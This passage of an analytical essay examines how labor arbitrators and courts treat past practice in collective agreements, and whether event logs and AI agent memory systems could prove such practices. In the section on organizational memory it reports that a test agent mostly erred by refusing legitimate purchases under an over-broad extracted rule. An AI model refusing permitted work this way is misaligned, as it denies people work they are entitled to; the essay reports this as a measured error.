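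The history therefore supports acceptance, or at least toleration, until 1992 and very little of either afterward. Whether the early years help the city depends on whether a side can withdraw its consent, and Mittenthal thought it could. If a practice binds only because both sides acquiesced in it, an objection during negotiations prevents the inference that the new contract continues it. On this view, Grendell's warning describes the normal way for such practices to end, and the union had objected well before its 1999 grievance. The city would have had a much better case if it had shown a trade. If the union had dropped its proposal one year in return for a raise, the city could have said that it had bought arrowing for the life of that contract, and Shulman would have recognized that as an agreement.

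### Discretion and the duty to bargain

Under a separate federal rule, private employers negotiating a first contract or a renewal must generally bargain with the union before changing working conditions. Some employers have defended a change as a continuation of past practice, but the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this duty, narrowed that defense in two decisions of August 2023. *Wendt Corporation and Shopmen's Local Union No. 576* (McFerran, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) concerned a company that had temporarily laid off ten workers during talks over its first contract and pointed to layoffs in five earlier years. The board found the earlier layoffs too irregular to count. A majority also held that changes involving a large measure of discretion are not a fixed practice, because the union cannot tell whether the employer has departed from it. The board also refused to count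 practices from before the workers had a union. In *Tecnocap*, it applied similar reasoning to practices that had developed under a management-rights clause in an expired contract. *NLRB Limits Employers' Right to Make Unilateral Changes Based on Past Practice*, by Tuzzo, Stanevich and DiGiovine, recounts that the employer had introduced 11- and 12-hour shifts on its own. Discretion weakens the employer's case under these decisions, whereas at Ford it left the company free to change its methods. Both decisions still stood in September 2026 but may soon be overruled. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Carey, the board's general counsel, announced that she intended to challenge them, while regional offices continued to apply existing law. Republicans had just gained the third vote that the board traditionally needs to overrule a precedent, according to Taft's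 *A New NLRB Majority* (2026). Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the first precedent they reversed concerned discipline for workers' outbursts.

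## How can a practice change written terms, and how does it end?

Whether both sides accepted a practice matters much more for some purposes than for others. Mittenthal found that an arbitrator can use a practice to clarify ambiguous words in the agreement, give content to general words, amend words that seem clear, or create a separate obligation on a subject the agreement never mentions. Pennsylvania's courts use nearly the same list, which the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (1989) took from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *County of Allegheny v. Allegheny County Prison Employees Independent Union* (1977). What a union or employer must prove, and how the practice can be ended, depend on which of these uses it is asking for.

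### Ambiguous and general words

Suppose an agreement promises a premium rate for work beyond eight hours "in a day". On Monday a worker keeps to his usual hours, 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., but on Tuesday his supervisor has him start at 6 a.m. and finish at 2 p.m. If "day" means a calendar day, he has worked eight hours each day and the company owes him nothing extra. If it means a work day, 24 hours counted from his regular starting time, then Monday's work day lasts until 8 a.m. on Tuesday. He has worked ten hours in that period, so the company owes him two hours at the premium rate.

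A dictionary supports either reading. But if the company has handled such cases the same way for years, Mittenthal would follow that practice as "the best evidence of what the language meant to those who wrote it." Negotiators trying to avoid a strike may leave a point vague on purpose, and Hogan added that an unclear clause sometimes lets one side save face.

Practice also helps define general terms. Agreements usually let an employer discipline workers only for "just cause", which nobody could define in advance for every case. People at the plant gradually define it through the cases they settle or let pass. Supervisors who have always overlooked five minutes' lateness, for example, have helped define just cause, at least until management gives notice of a change. Benjamin Aaron, in *The Uses of the Past in Arbitration* (1955), recalled an employee who received a two-day layoff for running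 in the aisles. People had ignored the rule about as often as they obeyed it, and on the same day a supervisor from another department had only reprimanded a second man for running in the same aisle. Aaron thought it wrong in principle to uphold such a penalty.

In 1994 Mittenthal added that neither of these uses requires proof of mutuality. The practice's existence is often enough, because the customary way of doing things is usually the correct way under the contract. Requiring less proof makes sense here because both sides have already agreed to the clause and dispute only its meaning. The arbitrator has to give "day" some meaning, and one side will be bound by a reading it opposes. Using a practice to choose that meaning doesn't create an obligation on a new subject.

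Elson was less comfortable with this. He noticed that arbitrators readily used the conduct of a foreman or a steward to interpret an ambiguous clause, yet ignored the same conduct when the clause was clear. He asked whether they should give it weight in both situations or be slow to do so in both. His question suggests a limit on the lower standard. If a payroll clerk always applied the calendar day and no one in the union could have noticed, an arbitrator can learn very little from the clerk's habit about what the union's negotiators meant.

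### Aaron's "only"

Aaron then considered a case in which the text seems to leave no room for practice. Under the agreement, seniority decides between employees of about equal skill and physical capacity "in the following situations only": promotions, downgrading, layoffs and transfers. The agreement also lets management direct the workforce except where another clause limits it, and it forbids the arbitrator to add to, subtract from or modify any provision. For five years the employer has also assigned overtime by seniority. When it suddenly stops, the union files a grievance.

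Many arbitrators would apply the plain-meaning rule from contract law, under which clear words settle what the two sides intended and later conduct is irrelevant. Overtime is not one of the four situations, so the employer would win under this rule.

Aaron concluded that the practice should control. He doubted that the negotiators had intended anything about overtime. They may have believed that their four situations covered everything. They may have listed just the situations they had already met, with an overzealous drafter adding "only" at the last moment, or they may have copied the clause from another company's agreement. He was not impressed that nobody had corrected the clause at the annual reopenings, since employers and unions are notorious for keeping obsolete wording rather than risking a new negotiation over it.

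He also pointed out that judges sometimes look beyond the plain meaning of a text. In one kind of case, a woman leaves $10,000 to "my cousin, Richard Norton". She has a cousin of that name whom she never knew, and another cousin, James, whom she knew and nicknamed Richard. Read literally, her words give the money to the cousin she never knew, but courts have found ways to avoid that result.

Mittenthal saw two arguments here. The argument from intention is that contract language is no clearer than the thinking behind it. If the negotiators overlooked overtime, the practice adds to an incomplete clause and contradicts nothing. The argument from amendment is that the employer and union have since changed their contract. They could do so by writing a new clause or settling a grievance, and if both agree, it should not matter that they express their agreement through conduct. People who hold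 this view call the contract a "living document". On this view, the arbitrator does not break the ban on modifying the agreement, because he or she only recognizes a change that the two sides have already made.

Mittenthal altered the example to separate the arguments. In the new version, the contract explicitly states that seniority shall not govern overtime, and the negotiators meant it. Later the union tells the employer that it approves of assigning overtime by seniority, and a practice of doing so develops. The argument from intention fails because the original intention was clear, but the argument from amendment still works because both sides agreed to the change.

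The outcome then depends on proof that both sides agreed to the change. Mittenthal would let an arbitrator infer agreement from a clear and consistent practice, but only if the evidence was strong enough to show that both sides had in effect accepted the modification. Pearce Davis, who commented on Aaron's example, wanted proof that the practice had begun with actual discussion and agreement.

Aaron's own facts look weak by either standard. A clause that applies seniority to only four matters does not forbid an employer to use it for a fifth, such as overtime. The clause left overtime to management, which could assign it by seniority every week for five years without departing from the text or promising to continue. Aaron partly allowed for this. If the employer had started the practice alone, believing it had the discretion to do so, he would have ruled for the union on the immediate grievance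 but treated the employer's attempt to stop as adequate notice for the future. He relied on the reasoning in a wartime ruling about bonuses that an employer who repeatedly raises reasonable expectations "has fettered his own discretion." Those expectations are a good reason to require notice, but they are not evidence that anyone amended the contract.

Hogan thought arbitrators should not overemphasize what he called a rare and unusual case. Since a right normally survives disuse, he held that clear language still controls in most cases where the company or union has not enforced it. Before letting practice add to a clear clause, he would check the negotiating record to see whether anyone had discussed the item and whether they had left it out deliberately or by accident. This is a sensible test of the argument from intention, if the record exists. Aaron expected that if an arbitrator simply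 asked the two sides what they had originally intended, their answers would be conflicting and inconclusive 99 times in 100.

Hogan's view has largely prevailed. In 1961 Mittenthal thought that a practice would override the contract's clear words if both sides had agreed to it. By 1994 he reported that most arbitrators would follow the clear words even then. He explained that the legal model of arbitration advocated by J. Noble Braden had prevailed over George Taylor's model, which treated arbitration as part of collective bargaining. Unions also warn their members that these cases are hard to win. The Michigan Corrections Organization's *Checklist for Past Practice* says that only "a few" arbitrators will treat the contract as a living document, and the New York State Nurses Association's *Understanding and Defending Past Practices at Work* describes practices that conflict with the contract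 as the hardest to prove.

This result is hard to defend in principle when both sides really did agree, because people who can change a contract by signing a page should be able to change it in other ways. It is easier to defend on practical grounds. Agreement by conduct is easy to claim and hard to verify, and anyone who wants to change a clause can ask the other side to sign something.

### Minnesota and Michigan on clear text

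Two state supreme courts had to decide how far a practice can change clear written terms, and in both cases the employer blamed a clerical oversight.

A 1969 plan gave the six real estate appraisers in Ramsey County, Minnesota, more vacation than other county employees but paid overtime only at the ordinary rate, and only when it was specifically authorized. The 1975 collective agreement gave fewer vacation days, paid overtime at time and a half, and required the county to apply its policies uniformly across the bargaining unit. The appraisers kept earning vacation at the old rate until March 1979, when the county computerized its personnel system and, by its own account, discovered the error. The union replied that the county had orally agreed to exempt the appraisers, and that they had relied on this by not claiming the better overtime pay.

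The arbitrator acknowledged that the text was clear but still ruled for the appraisers, on condition that the old limits on their overtime also continued. A lower court vacated the award, but the Minnesota Supreme Court restored it in 1981 in *Ramsey County v. AFSCME, Council 91, Local 8*. Justice Amdahl treated the text and the practice as two kinds of evidence about what the county and union intended, and left it to the arbitrator to decide which was more persuasive. A court could overturn the award only for "manifest disregard of the agreement", not because the judges would have decided differently.

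Justice Peterson dissented, citing a clause that forbade the arbitrator to "amend, modify, nullify, ignore, add to, or subtract from" the contract. He thought that an administrative mistake could not be a practice, and that the majority had made such mistakes impossible to correct.

The Michigan Supreme Court set a much stricter test in *Port Huron Educ. Ass'n v. Port Huron Area School Dist* (1996). The school district's agreement gave teachers who worked less than a full year health insurance for a proportionate part of the year. From 1983 to 1987, the district hired eleven teachers midyear and paid for insurance for all of them through the summer. Hiring eight more in 1987–88 led the district to reread the agreement, and it told them it would not cover August. The union claimed that an established practice entitled them to coverage for the full summer.

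Justice Boyle's majority opinion set two standards. Where an agreement is silent or ambiguous, tacit acceptance of a practice is enough, and an arbitrator may find it if a party "knew or should have known" of the practice. Where the text is clear, the party relying on the practice must show a meeting of the minds. The Port Huron union therefore had to prove that the district had knowingly paid for the full summer despite the contract and had intended the payments to replace the contract's terms. The evidence showed that the district had overlooked one to three people a year on a payroll of more than 600, and the union lost.

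Justice Cavanagh thought the clause became ambiguous when read together with the practice, particularly since the two sides had signed it again each year. Under that reading, almost no text would count as clear, because any long conflict between words and conduct would create the ambiguity that makes conduct decisive.

A union met Michigan's demanding test the same day, in *Detroit Police Officers Ass'n v. City of Detroit* (1996), a Michigan Supreme Court case about disability pensions for police officers and fire fighters. Cavanagh wrote the majority opinion. Under the city charter, the pension trustees decided whether a disability resulted from the person's duties. In practice, perhaps from as early as 1941, doctors had decided this, with appeals to a medical review board. In December 1990 the trustees tried to take back that power. The union produced minutes from 1984 to 1990 showing that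 the trustees had accepted more than a hundred of the medical board's decisions on this question as final. The city's attorney admitted this history. The trustees had also written forms asking the medical board whether an injury was connected to duty and describing its answer as binding on everyone.

The court rightly found the forms overwhelming evidence of agreement, because the trustees could hardly have overlooked a procedure they had written as a rule into their own forms. Three of the seven justices accepted the new test but would have sent the case back to the state labor commission to apply it.

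The same court later called this "an exceedingly high burden" in an opinion attached to the Michigan Employment Relations Commission's *Decision and Order on Remand* (2013). The case involved Macomb County, where retirees could take a smaller pension that would continue for a surviving beneficiary. The county's ordinance required this pension to be equal in value to the standard one, but from 1982 the county had calculated it with a life-expectancy table for women, whatever the retiree's sex, which made it worth more than the standard pension. After 24 years the county's retirement commission voted 4 to 3 to adopt a blended table. The unions complained that the county had refused to bargain over the change.

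Chief Justice Young found nothing in the record except the unions' expectation that the old table would continue. The ordinance required the retirement commission to adopt tables "from time to time", and the collective agreements that took effect in 2005 did not change that discretion. Two dissenters argued that the commission had chosen the table in 1982 knowing it would not produce equal values, and that 24 years of deliberate use had therefore modified the contract.

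The dissenters were right that the case differed from Port Huron, where the district hadn't noticed what it was doing. But a body with the power to choose tables can knowingly choose a generous one without promising to keep it. The Detroit forms went further by stating that the medical board's answer was binding.

The Minnesota and Michigan courts were answering somewhat different questions. The Minnesota court was reviewing an award by an arbitrator whom the contract had authorized to interpret it, and the court deferred. In Port Huron, the Michigan case, the union had withdrawn its grievance before arbitration and claimed instead that the district had broken its statutory duty to bargain. Young even wrote in the Macomb case that an arbitrator is ordinarily best equipped to decide whether a practice has become a new term.

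The courts disagree about whether an employer must know of a practice to be bound by it. Amdahl would let an arbitrator hold an employer to conduct it should have noticed, but in Michigan that is not enough to overcome clear text. Michigan's rule seems better for true clerical errors, since an employer that fails to notice a payment has not agreed to it. But the Ramsey appraisers had more than an error on their side. According to testimony, nobody raised their vacations in the negotiations because the county had given assurances that the old policy would continue, and the union said the appraisers had forgone overtime pay as a result. If a Michigan tribunal had believed that testimony, the appraisers might have won there too.

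### When the agreement is silent

In the remaining use, the agreement has no relevant terms, and the union or employer wants the arbitrator to enforce the practice as binding on its own. Shulman's test of mutual agreement matters most in these cases, and employers and unions approach them with opposite ideas of what a collective agreement is.

Employers usually rely on reserved rights, the view that management could run the plant as it liked before there was a union and keeps every freedom it has not given up in bargaining. The employer may therefore end a practice, however old it is, unless the agreement requires the employer to continue it. Unions answer that the negotiators know how the plant works, and that they leave an existing paid lunch out of the contract because nobody has proposed to abolish it. They conclude that a practice that goes unchallenged in bargaining is part of what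 both sides agreed to.

Aaron thought that when the two sides have consistently followed a practice the contract doesn't address, few people would deny that they had shown their intent as clearly as if they had written it down. Ordinary contract law offers some support. Mittenthal cited court decisions that let custom set a broker's commission, and one that admitted a practice between railroads and their employees as evidence of an implied agreement to pay time and a half for overtime.

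He was still uneasy about where an arbitrator gets the authority to imply such a term. Judges who imply terms can appeal to morality, social policy or legal duty. An arbitrator works for the employer and union, not the public, so the only proper source for an implied term is their shared understanding.

These theories determine which side must raise an issue in bargaining. Under the reserved-rights view, the union must get every benefit it values into writing, while under the view that existing conditions continue, the employer must raise every practice it wants to end. Neither rule works without exceptions. Taken literally, the first would let an employer cancel paid lunches the day after signing, and the second would let a union stop the company from replacing hand-controlled grinding machines with automatic ones. The arbitrators Mittenthal described started from the union's premise and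 then looked for ways to limit it.

It can also be unclear whether an agreement is silent. King Spry, a law firm, describes a dispute in Lackawanna County, Pennsylvania, where the collective agreement's list of paid holidays included neither Christmas Eve nor New Year's Eve. From 1998 to 2015 the county gave half of its employees Christmas Eve off and the other half New Year's Eve, and called it a "gift day". When the county stopped, the union filed a grievance, and in 2018 the Commonwealth Court agreed that there was a past practice. One can read a list of holidays as silent about other days, or as excluding them as firmly as Aaron's "only". Judsen's overtime article raised the same difficulty. Overcoming clear text takes much more proof than filling a gap, so the choice between these readings may decide the case.

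### Clauses that exclude or preserve practices

Employers and unions can settle much of this when they write the contract. An integration clause, or "zipper" clause, states that the written agreement is complete. Mittenthal quotes one from General Electric's contract with the electrical workers' union, under which "no implied restrictions or obligations inhere in this Agreement". He thought an arbitrator in 1960 might well have enforced a ten-minute paid wash-up that the contract never mentioned, but surely could not under this clause.

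Local 802 AFM's *When Is a Past Practice Binding*, a musicians' union guide, says such a clause means there are no enforceable past practices. That is correct for practices that create separate obligations, but it may be too pessimistic about other uses of practice. An arbitrator who consults practice to learn what "day" means is not adding an implied obligation to the contract. To prevent that use too, an employer needs a broader clause. Mittenthal found one in an auto-parts maker's agreement with the autoworkers, which declared all practices and customs not spelled out in the contract "abolished, null and void". He took this to rule out practice even as an aid to interpretation. A clause this broad gives the employer certainty about its commitments, but both sides lose a way to resolve the contract's vague words, because an arbitrator can no longer look at how they have always been read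 at the plant.

A clause that bars the arbitrator from modifying the agreement, as in Aaron's example and at Ramsey County, limits what the arbitrator may do, whereas an integration clause describes what the two sides have agreed to. This is why Aaron and Amdahl could argue that a practice can change written terms despite such a limit on the arbitrator.

Other clauses preserve past practices. Some cover a single subject, such as bidding for vacant jobs "in accordance with past practice", while others cover every condition that the contract does not specify. These clauses can also favor the employer. In the federal appeals decision reported as *807 F.2d 1416*, a national agreement at the Trailways bus lines let the company "continue to enjoy" the practices it had previously observed in its separate seniority units.

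The steel industry's version is the most developed. The typical steel agreement keeps "local working conditions" in effect for its whole term if they have existed regularly under the circumstances to which they apply. According to Mittenthal, the practice must also provide a benefit beyond those in the agreement, and steel arbitrators judge this objectively. They ask whether an ordinary employee in that job would reasonably regard it as a substantial benefit, regardless of whether the employees who complained like it.

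These clauses largely remove the need to prove mutual agreement, because the employer and union have agreed in advance to honor a whole class of practices. However, management cannot be sure what it has committed to, since nobody can list everything such a clause covers. The steelworkers' clause was important enough to both sides to provoke an industrywide strike in the late 1950s. Managements elsewhere resisted similar clauses because they feared being unable to change their present methods.

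### Ending a practice

A practice that stands as a separate obligation lasts for the life of the agreement. To end it, the employer must repudiate it by telling the union during negotiations that it will no longer consent. The union then has to get the practice into writing, or it will not bind anyone under the new contract. This is because an arbitrator cannot infer consent from a side that has just objected, as with the fire fighters' union in Cleveland.

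The Second Circuit's decision in *The Torrington Company v. Metal Products Workers Union Local 1645* (1966) shows how messy it can be to repudiate a practice. For twenty years the Connecticut company had given employees up to an hour off with pay to vote. It announced the end of the policy in its newsletter in December 1962, midway through a contract that did not allow the union to take the matter to arbitration. In August 1963, at the first meeting over a new contract, the company said it would not restore the benefit, and the union included it in its written demands. Later proposals from both sides left it out. After a 16-week strike, they signed an agreement in January 1964 that did not mention voting.

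The arbitrator enforced the practice. He reasoned that the company was seeking the change and had withdrawn it by leaving the subject out of its later proposals. Two of the three appeals judges refused to enforce his award. They reasoned that the company had already ended the policy and said so, and that it was up to the union to win the benefit back.

Judge Feinberg dissented. He thought the effect of the company's announcement was exactly the kind of question the contract gave to the arbitrator, even if the arbitrator decided it wrongly. He also noted that the new agreement had dropped the words confining arbitrators to its express terms. The Minnesota court later preferred an approach like his on who should decide. The majority's result fits Mittenthal's account of how practices end, because the company had given timely notice in bargaining and the union did not obtain a clause preserving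 the practice.

Repudiating a practice does not end it if the practice gives an ambiguous clause its meaning. Suppose the company announces in bargaining that it no longer accepts the work-day reading of "day", but the overtime clause goes into the new contract unchanged. "Day" keeps its old meaning, because the word still has to mean something and the two sides have chosen to use it again after years of reading it one way. To change that meaning, the company must persuade the union to rewrite or remove the clause. Less may be necessary when the contract's words are general. In the lateness example, notice to the employees is enough, even before the contract expires.

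The living-document view implies that once a practice has amended clear text, only mutual agreement can change it back. This is harder to apply when both sides sign a new contract that still contains the contradicted clause. Cavanagh thought that they had then adopted the clause as they had been applying it. In the Macomb case, Young instead treated the renewal as reaffirming the text. Young's inference is the more natural one when nobody discussed the conflict. Renewing a silent contract can carry a practice forward because nothing in the text opposes it, but a contrary clause is at least some evidence that the negotiators wanted what it provides.

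Any practice can also lapse, even in the middle of a contract, when the conditions that gave rise to it no longer exist. In Mittenthal's example, crane operators at a plant handle extremely hot materials and have received relief time during their shifts for years. The employer installs air conditioning in one cab and stops that operator's relief. If the company gave relief because of the heat, it has a good reason to stop. If it gave relief because running the cranes takes great concentration and care, the relief should continue, since air conditioning doesn't change those demands. In either case, the operators in the other cabs keep their relief.

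Torrington made an argument of this kind when it said that longer voting hours and the switch from paper ballots to voting machines had made paid time off unnecessary. The judges did not rest their decision on this argument, which would have been sound only if the hour was meant to let employees vote and not also as a small paid benefit.

Steel agreements turn the idea into a rule. An employer may change a local working condition if it has changed "the basis for the existence" of that condition, and if that change reasonably accounts for the change in the condition. Management may reduce a five-man crew if new equipment substantially reduces the crew's work, but not merely because it has found that four men could manage with less idle time or a different division of duties. If management improves the process but leaves the crew at five, the larger crew may become a new local working condition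 under the new process, and management then loses the chance to reduce it.

This is also why an early misjudgment can bind a steel company when a payroll error did not bind the Port Huron schools. The mill's supervisors knew that five men were working and were wrong only about how many the job needed. The school district did not know it was paying more than the contract required. The Michigan court cited similar rulings about mistaken payments. In one, a county had insured part-time employees for over a year before it noticed the mistake, and it was allowed to refuse the benefit to new part-time employees.

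The New York State Nurses Association tells members that management must bargain with the union before ending a practice on the ground that conditions have changed. It advises that unions have a weaker claim over methods of work. For example, if new technology makes machines easier to run and management assigns each worker three instead of two, the union probably cannot claim a practice of running two, but it can usually demand bargaining over the change.

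### The decline of practice

In 1961 Mittenthal called past practice one of the most useful and most common aids in deciding grievances. By 1994 he no longer thought so. Arbitrators had changed their minds about clear text, but he thought a more important reason was that employers and unions had made their contracts longer and more detailed. Agreements of 30 pages had grown to 100, and agreements of 50 pages to 200. In 1960 an arbitrator might have needed evidence of how the plant had used a general overtime clause before applying it. A generation later the same clause would contain all the rules and subrules that had once been practices, and the parties would argue about how to read them.

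Employers' lawyers had also learned that arbitrators might turn an old practice into an obligation, and they negotiated integration clauses to prevent it. In the ten years or so before 1994, competition and slow growth led employers to demand concessions. More often than not, they asked workers to give up practices, which employers called work rules, rather than accept lower wages or poorer health benefits. Where preservation clauses survived, managements became skilled at limiting them. Steel companies in particular became expert at producing the changes in basis that their agreements required to end a practice.

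This is one very experienced arbitrator's judgment, not a count of awards, and the Lackawanna ruling shows that a union could still win on practice in 2018. But his explanation is plausible, and longer contracts probably weaken practice in other ways too. If a 200-page agreement regulates overtime in detail but omits wash-up time, an arbitrator has more reason to think the negotiators left it out on purpose. Such an agreement also has many more clear clauses that a practice could contradict.

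## What can an organization's records prove about its practices?

The two sides may disagree about what people actually did before they even reach the question of whether a practice is binding. In his 1952 Ford decision, Shulman complained of hearings where the union's witnesses remembered only the occasions when the work had gone their way, supervisors remembered only the others, and both left out important circumstances. He wrote that inquiry into past practice commonly led into "a bog of contradictions, fragments, doubts, and one-sided views".

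Mittenthal found that when the facts were in dispute, the side relying on a practice often failed to prove it. An arbitrator faced with conflicting testimony would almost certainly decide the grievance on some other basis. Unless the arbitrator chose which witnesses to believe, only written records of the events could settle what had happened. Mittenthal thought such records might be the best evidence, but plants seldom kept records of schedules and work assignments for long, and the surviving ones could be incomplete or too costly to make usable. As a result, arbitrators mostly recognized practices where the employer and union already agreed on what people had done. A side relying on a real custom must often have lost when the other side denied it and nobody had written it down.

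### From scarce paper to logged work

Records of this kind are no longer scarce. Since about 2011, companies have used event logs to reconstruct how work really flows, and around 2013 technical teams began moving operational decisions into searchable chat channels, according to Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, an analyst's commentary. AI has also greatly reduced the work of reading these records. A model could now compare years of call sheets like those at Genesis with the overtime totals, and do the tedious matching of assignments to jobs that Mittenthal's two electrical crews would have required.

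Finding old records is easier than knowing which of them still apply. To help with this, developers began in 2025 and 2026 to build "organizational memory", a shared store that AI agents consult before they act. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the software company SAP Signavio. The store breaks policies and procedures into "process atoms", each holding a single rule with its source, the situation where it applies, the required action and the reason for it. Garrett's definition of a practice also paired a situation with a response, and the recorded reason is Hogan's "why".

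They tested the memory on an agent that handled purchase requests for an invented company with 11 purchasing rules. Across ten scenarios, the agent reached the correct outcome in 88 or 95 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 30 percent without access to the rules and 70 or 80 percent with ordinary document search. In most of the remaining errors, the agent refused a legitimate purchase because the software had extracted a rule with too broad a scope, a mistake Mittenthal also warned arbitrators against.

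The design also allows the system to learn from conduct. If people keep correcting an agent in the same way, their correction becomes a candidate rule, which a human expert can approve or reject. But the test used only PDFs with the rules already written in them, so it doesn't show that the system can find unwritten rules.

Organizations also reverse policies without removing the old documents, so a policy set in March and reversed in September leaves two conflicting records. Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026), in *Mem++*, point out that some memory systems, built for conversations with one person, treat each later statement as an update, so a proposal can overwrite an approved decision. Their system keeps every document whole, with its date, and the model that answers the question chooses between versions. They tested it on 73 questions about 443 documents from one fictional organization.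 It scored 68 out of 100 on questions about which decision had replaced which. On questions about the chain of reasons behind a decision, neither it nor any of the systems it was compared with reached 23.

The models in those comparisons were small and are now old, but the system's overall score stayed at about 57 when the researchers switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a better model may not be enough. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) reports that training can reduce models' trouble telling current facts from outdated ones, so it may help at least with decisions that have been replaced.

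A third design labels each record by its role. *Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Bottino, Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) separates binding decisions from plans, hypotheses, observations and open questions. These labels might have stopped the agent in Qadri's study from treating speculative notes as law. But the scheme has no obvious place for a custom. Since nobody decided on it, a custom would probably be recorded as a series of observations, which the scheme defines as a "weak uninterpreted signal" and gives a starting priority of 0.40, compared with 1.00 for a decision. Judsen's wash-up pay would have started with a much lower priority than any memo that contradicted it.

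In a small pilot, a model that read all the documents gave better answers than one using the labeled memory (0.83 against 0.56 on the pilot's scale), but it had to read 42 times as much text. The model using the labeled memory was better at flagging missing information, which it did in all ten runs of one question, compared with five of ten for the model that read everything. Anyone trying to prove a practice needs to know what evidence is missing, because those gaps often decide the case.

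### Context graphs and their doubters

In December 2025, Gupta and Garg of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital argued in *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity* that the next great software platforms would be systems of record for decisions, which they called context graphs. A context graph would resemble a body of case law, storing the exceptions and approvals people granted, with the reasons, so that an agent facing a new request could search them as precedent. The trillion-dollar figure is the two investors' guess about a market.

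Researchers have since worked out parts of the idea. *DNative-Twin* (2026) records what informed a decision separately from what authorized it. This distinction would have helped with Elson's question about foremen and stewards, because an approval log usually shows who clicked the button but may not show whether that person had the authority to commit anyone else. *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (2026) links contracts to their reviewers and approval tasks, but uses the links for alerts, such as when a contract will expire in four days and no renewal is under way. It doesn't treat earlier approvals as precedent.

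Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, doubts that the necessary records exist. People make most decisions implicitly and never record them. When they do record a reason, they often write it afterward to justify what they have already done. It is also hard to tell when a later decision has replaced an earlier one, and to connect a decision to its results. Teams may even use different names for the same document, such as "PR FAQ" and "6-pager". Dadhich works for Maximem, which sells agent memory and says it has solved most of these problems.

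Forrester adds that storing decisions is easier than keeping track of who made each one, under what authority, and whether it still holds. Without that tracking, agents will learn from outdated precedents.

Calling these entries "precedent" also overstates their authority. An arbitrator's award follows a hearing in which both sides argued, but an exception in a ticketing system may have been approved by a hurried manager who heard only from the person requesting it. Twenty such approvals could be a practice or just favors of the kind Hogan did not want arbitrators to hold against anyone.

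### Claims, attestations and authority

The most careful treatment of conflicting records comes from a computer security paper, *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026). It starts with two storage folders that anyone on the internet can apparently read. One holds images for a public website, so the security warning about it can be ignored. The other holds payment data, but someone has accepted the risk in a signed document for a temporary purpose, and no public route reaches the folder. The computer settings are identical in both cases, and only people's documents show the difference.

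Their system turns such documents into claims, each a distinct statement such as "the platform team manages production databases". Each time a source makes that statement, the system adds an attestation, which stores the exact words, the author, the date, the source's authority and the period for which the statement is supposed to hold. If a source revises its own earlier claim, the new claim replaces the old one, which the system keeps as history. If two sources contradict each other, the system keeps both claims and marks them as in conflict. When all of a claim's attestations have expired, the claim goes dormant, but it can return if someone makes it again.

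The system calculates a claim's strength afresh whenever an agent asks for it. Strength depends on the number of distinct sources, their authority, the date of the latest one, and whether any of them is still within its validity window. Authority is the highest value that any single source reaches:

authority = max (base weight of the source type × judged weight of this source)

Suppose a signed policy has a base weight of 0.9 and a model rates this copy 1.0, meaning fully official. Three chat remarks each have a base weight of 0.3 and a rating of 0.5. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.9 for the policy and 0.15 for each remark, and a claim that all four support has an authority of 0.9. The remarks add corroboration without lowering the claim's authority. Yavin and colleagues do not specify how the system combines authority with the other three inputs.

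This approach makes sense for security but would give wrong results for past practice. If a policy manual, a payroll guide and a manager's memo all state that wash-up time is unpaid, they count as three sources, one of them highly authoritative, even though all three come from management. A practice is mutual only to the extent that the less committed side accepts it. A system built to detect mutuality would have to score the evidence of the employer's and the union's acceptance separately and use the lower score, whereas this one uses the highest score from anyone.

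The researchers tested the design on a live company environment. They measured extraction against 1,355 claims from six documents, including policies and audit material. Several AI models had found these claims and another had settled their disagreements, so a claim that all the models missed would not count against the system. The system recovered 80 percent of the claims, and 87 percent of what it extracted matched the list. Only 0.5 percent of its claims had no support in the source. Its errors were therefore mostly omissions, which are dangerous in a dispute over practice because the missing claims might include the one letter in which the union objected.

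They then gave an agent 30 tasks in which a report described a security problem that the live system no longer had. The agent pointed out the conflict in 97% of them. An agent that always announced a conflict would have scored perfectly, since every task contained one, so the researchers also checked whether the agent had found the evidence. It retrieved the right part of the report 98% of the time, and its query of the live system matched the reference query 91% of the time. This makes lucky guessing unlikely but doesn't measure false alarms. In 32 other tasks, the agent had to judge whether an asset satisfied a particular policy clause. The asset complied in half of them, and the agent scored 83%.

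A similar agent could probably have spotted that Judsen's overtime article and its payroll disagreed. But the researchers deliberately did not score which source the agent treated as correct, because they regard that as a choice for whoever deploys it. In an arbitration, that choice is what the parties are disputing. The researchers all work for Sola Security, whose earlier products the system extends. They did not test it on tickets or conversations, where people at work do much of their objecting and going along.

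### What each kind of record can show

Arbitrators' tests call for several kinds of evidence, and organizations keep some of them much better than others.

| Element | Records that would show it | What those records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Payroll, schedules, completed tickets, approvals | Work that people did without logging it; entries for things that never happened |
| Exceptions | Gaps and overrides in the same logs; corrections, back pay, settlements | Whether someone skipped a step or only failed to record it; whether anyone saw the departure as a breach |
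| Circumstances | Staffing, production levels, equipment and contract terms on each date | Conditions nobody measured; alternatives nobody considered |
| Knowledge | Recipients of messages, attendance lists, access logs, signed approvals | Whether people read or understood what they received; what they saw for themselves on the floor |
| Objection | Grievances, bargaining proposals, minutes, messages | Spoken complaints; complaints that people were afraid to make; the union's own files |
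| Purpose | Memos, proposals and minutes from when the practice began | Reasons that everyone took for granted; the real reason, where someone wrote a better-sounding one later |

Even the first two rows are less secure than they look. Researchers in process mining, the field that reconstructs work from event logs, have catalogued the ways a log can differ from what happened. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) notes that a step someone performed but failed to record leaves the same gap as a step someone skipped. An AI that counts gaps as exceptions might therefore reject a consistent practice because of careless data entry. *In System Alignments we Trust!* (2025) also covers the opposite error, in which the log contains events that never took place. The best protection is a second, independent record. The Genesis steward was right to threaten to request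 phone records, since a supervisor can write down a call without making it.

The circumstances of a practice are easy to miss because they are usually recorded in a different system from the practice itself. In Mittenthal's department X, the work-assignment records would show the same employees getting the extra work every time, but only the plant's schedule would show that every occasion fell in a 40-hour week. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) found a related gap in AI agents' records of their own decisions. An agent may confirm that supplier A is eligible without looking at B and C, so its record contains nothing about them. Someone who later reads a hundred such records could conclude that the company prefers A, even though nobody had compared A with B or C.

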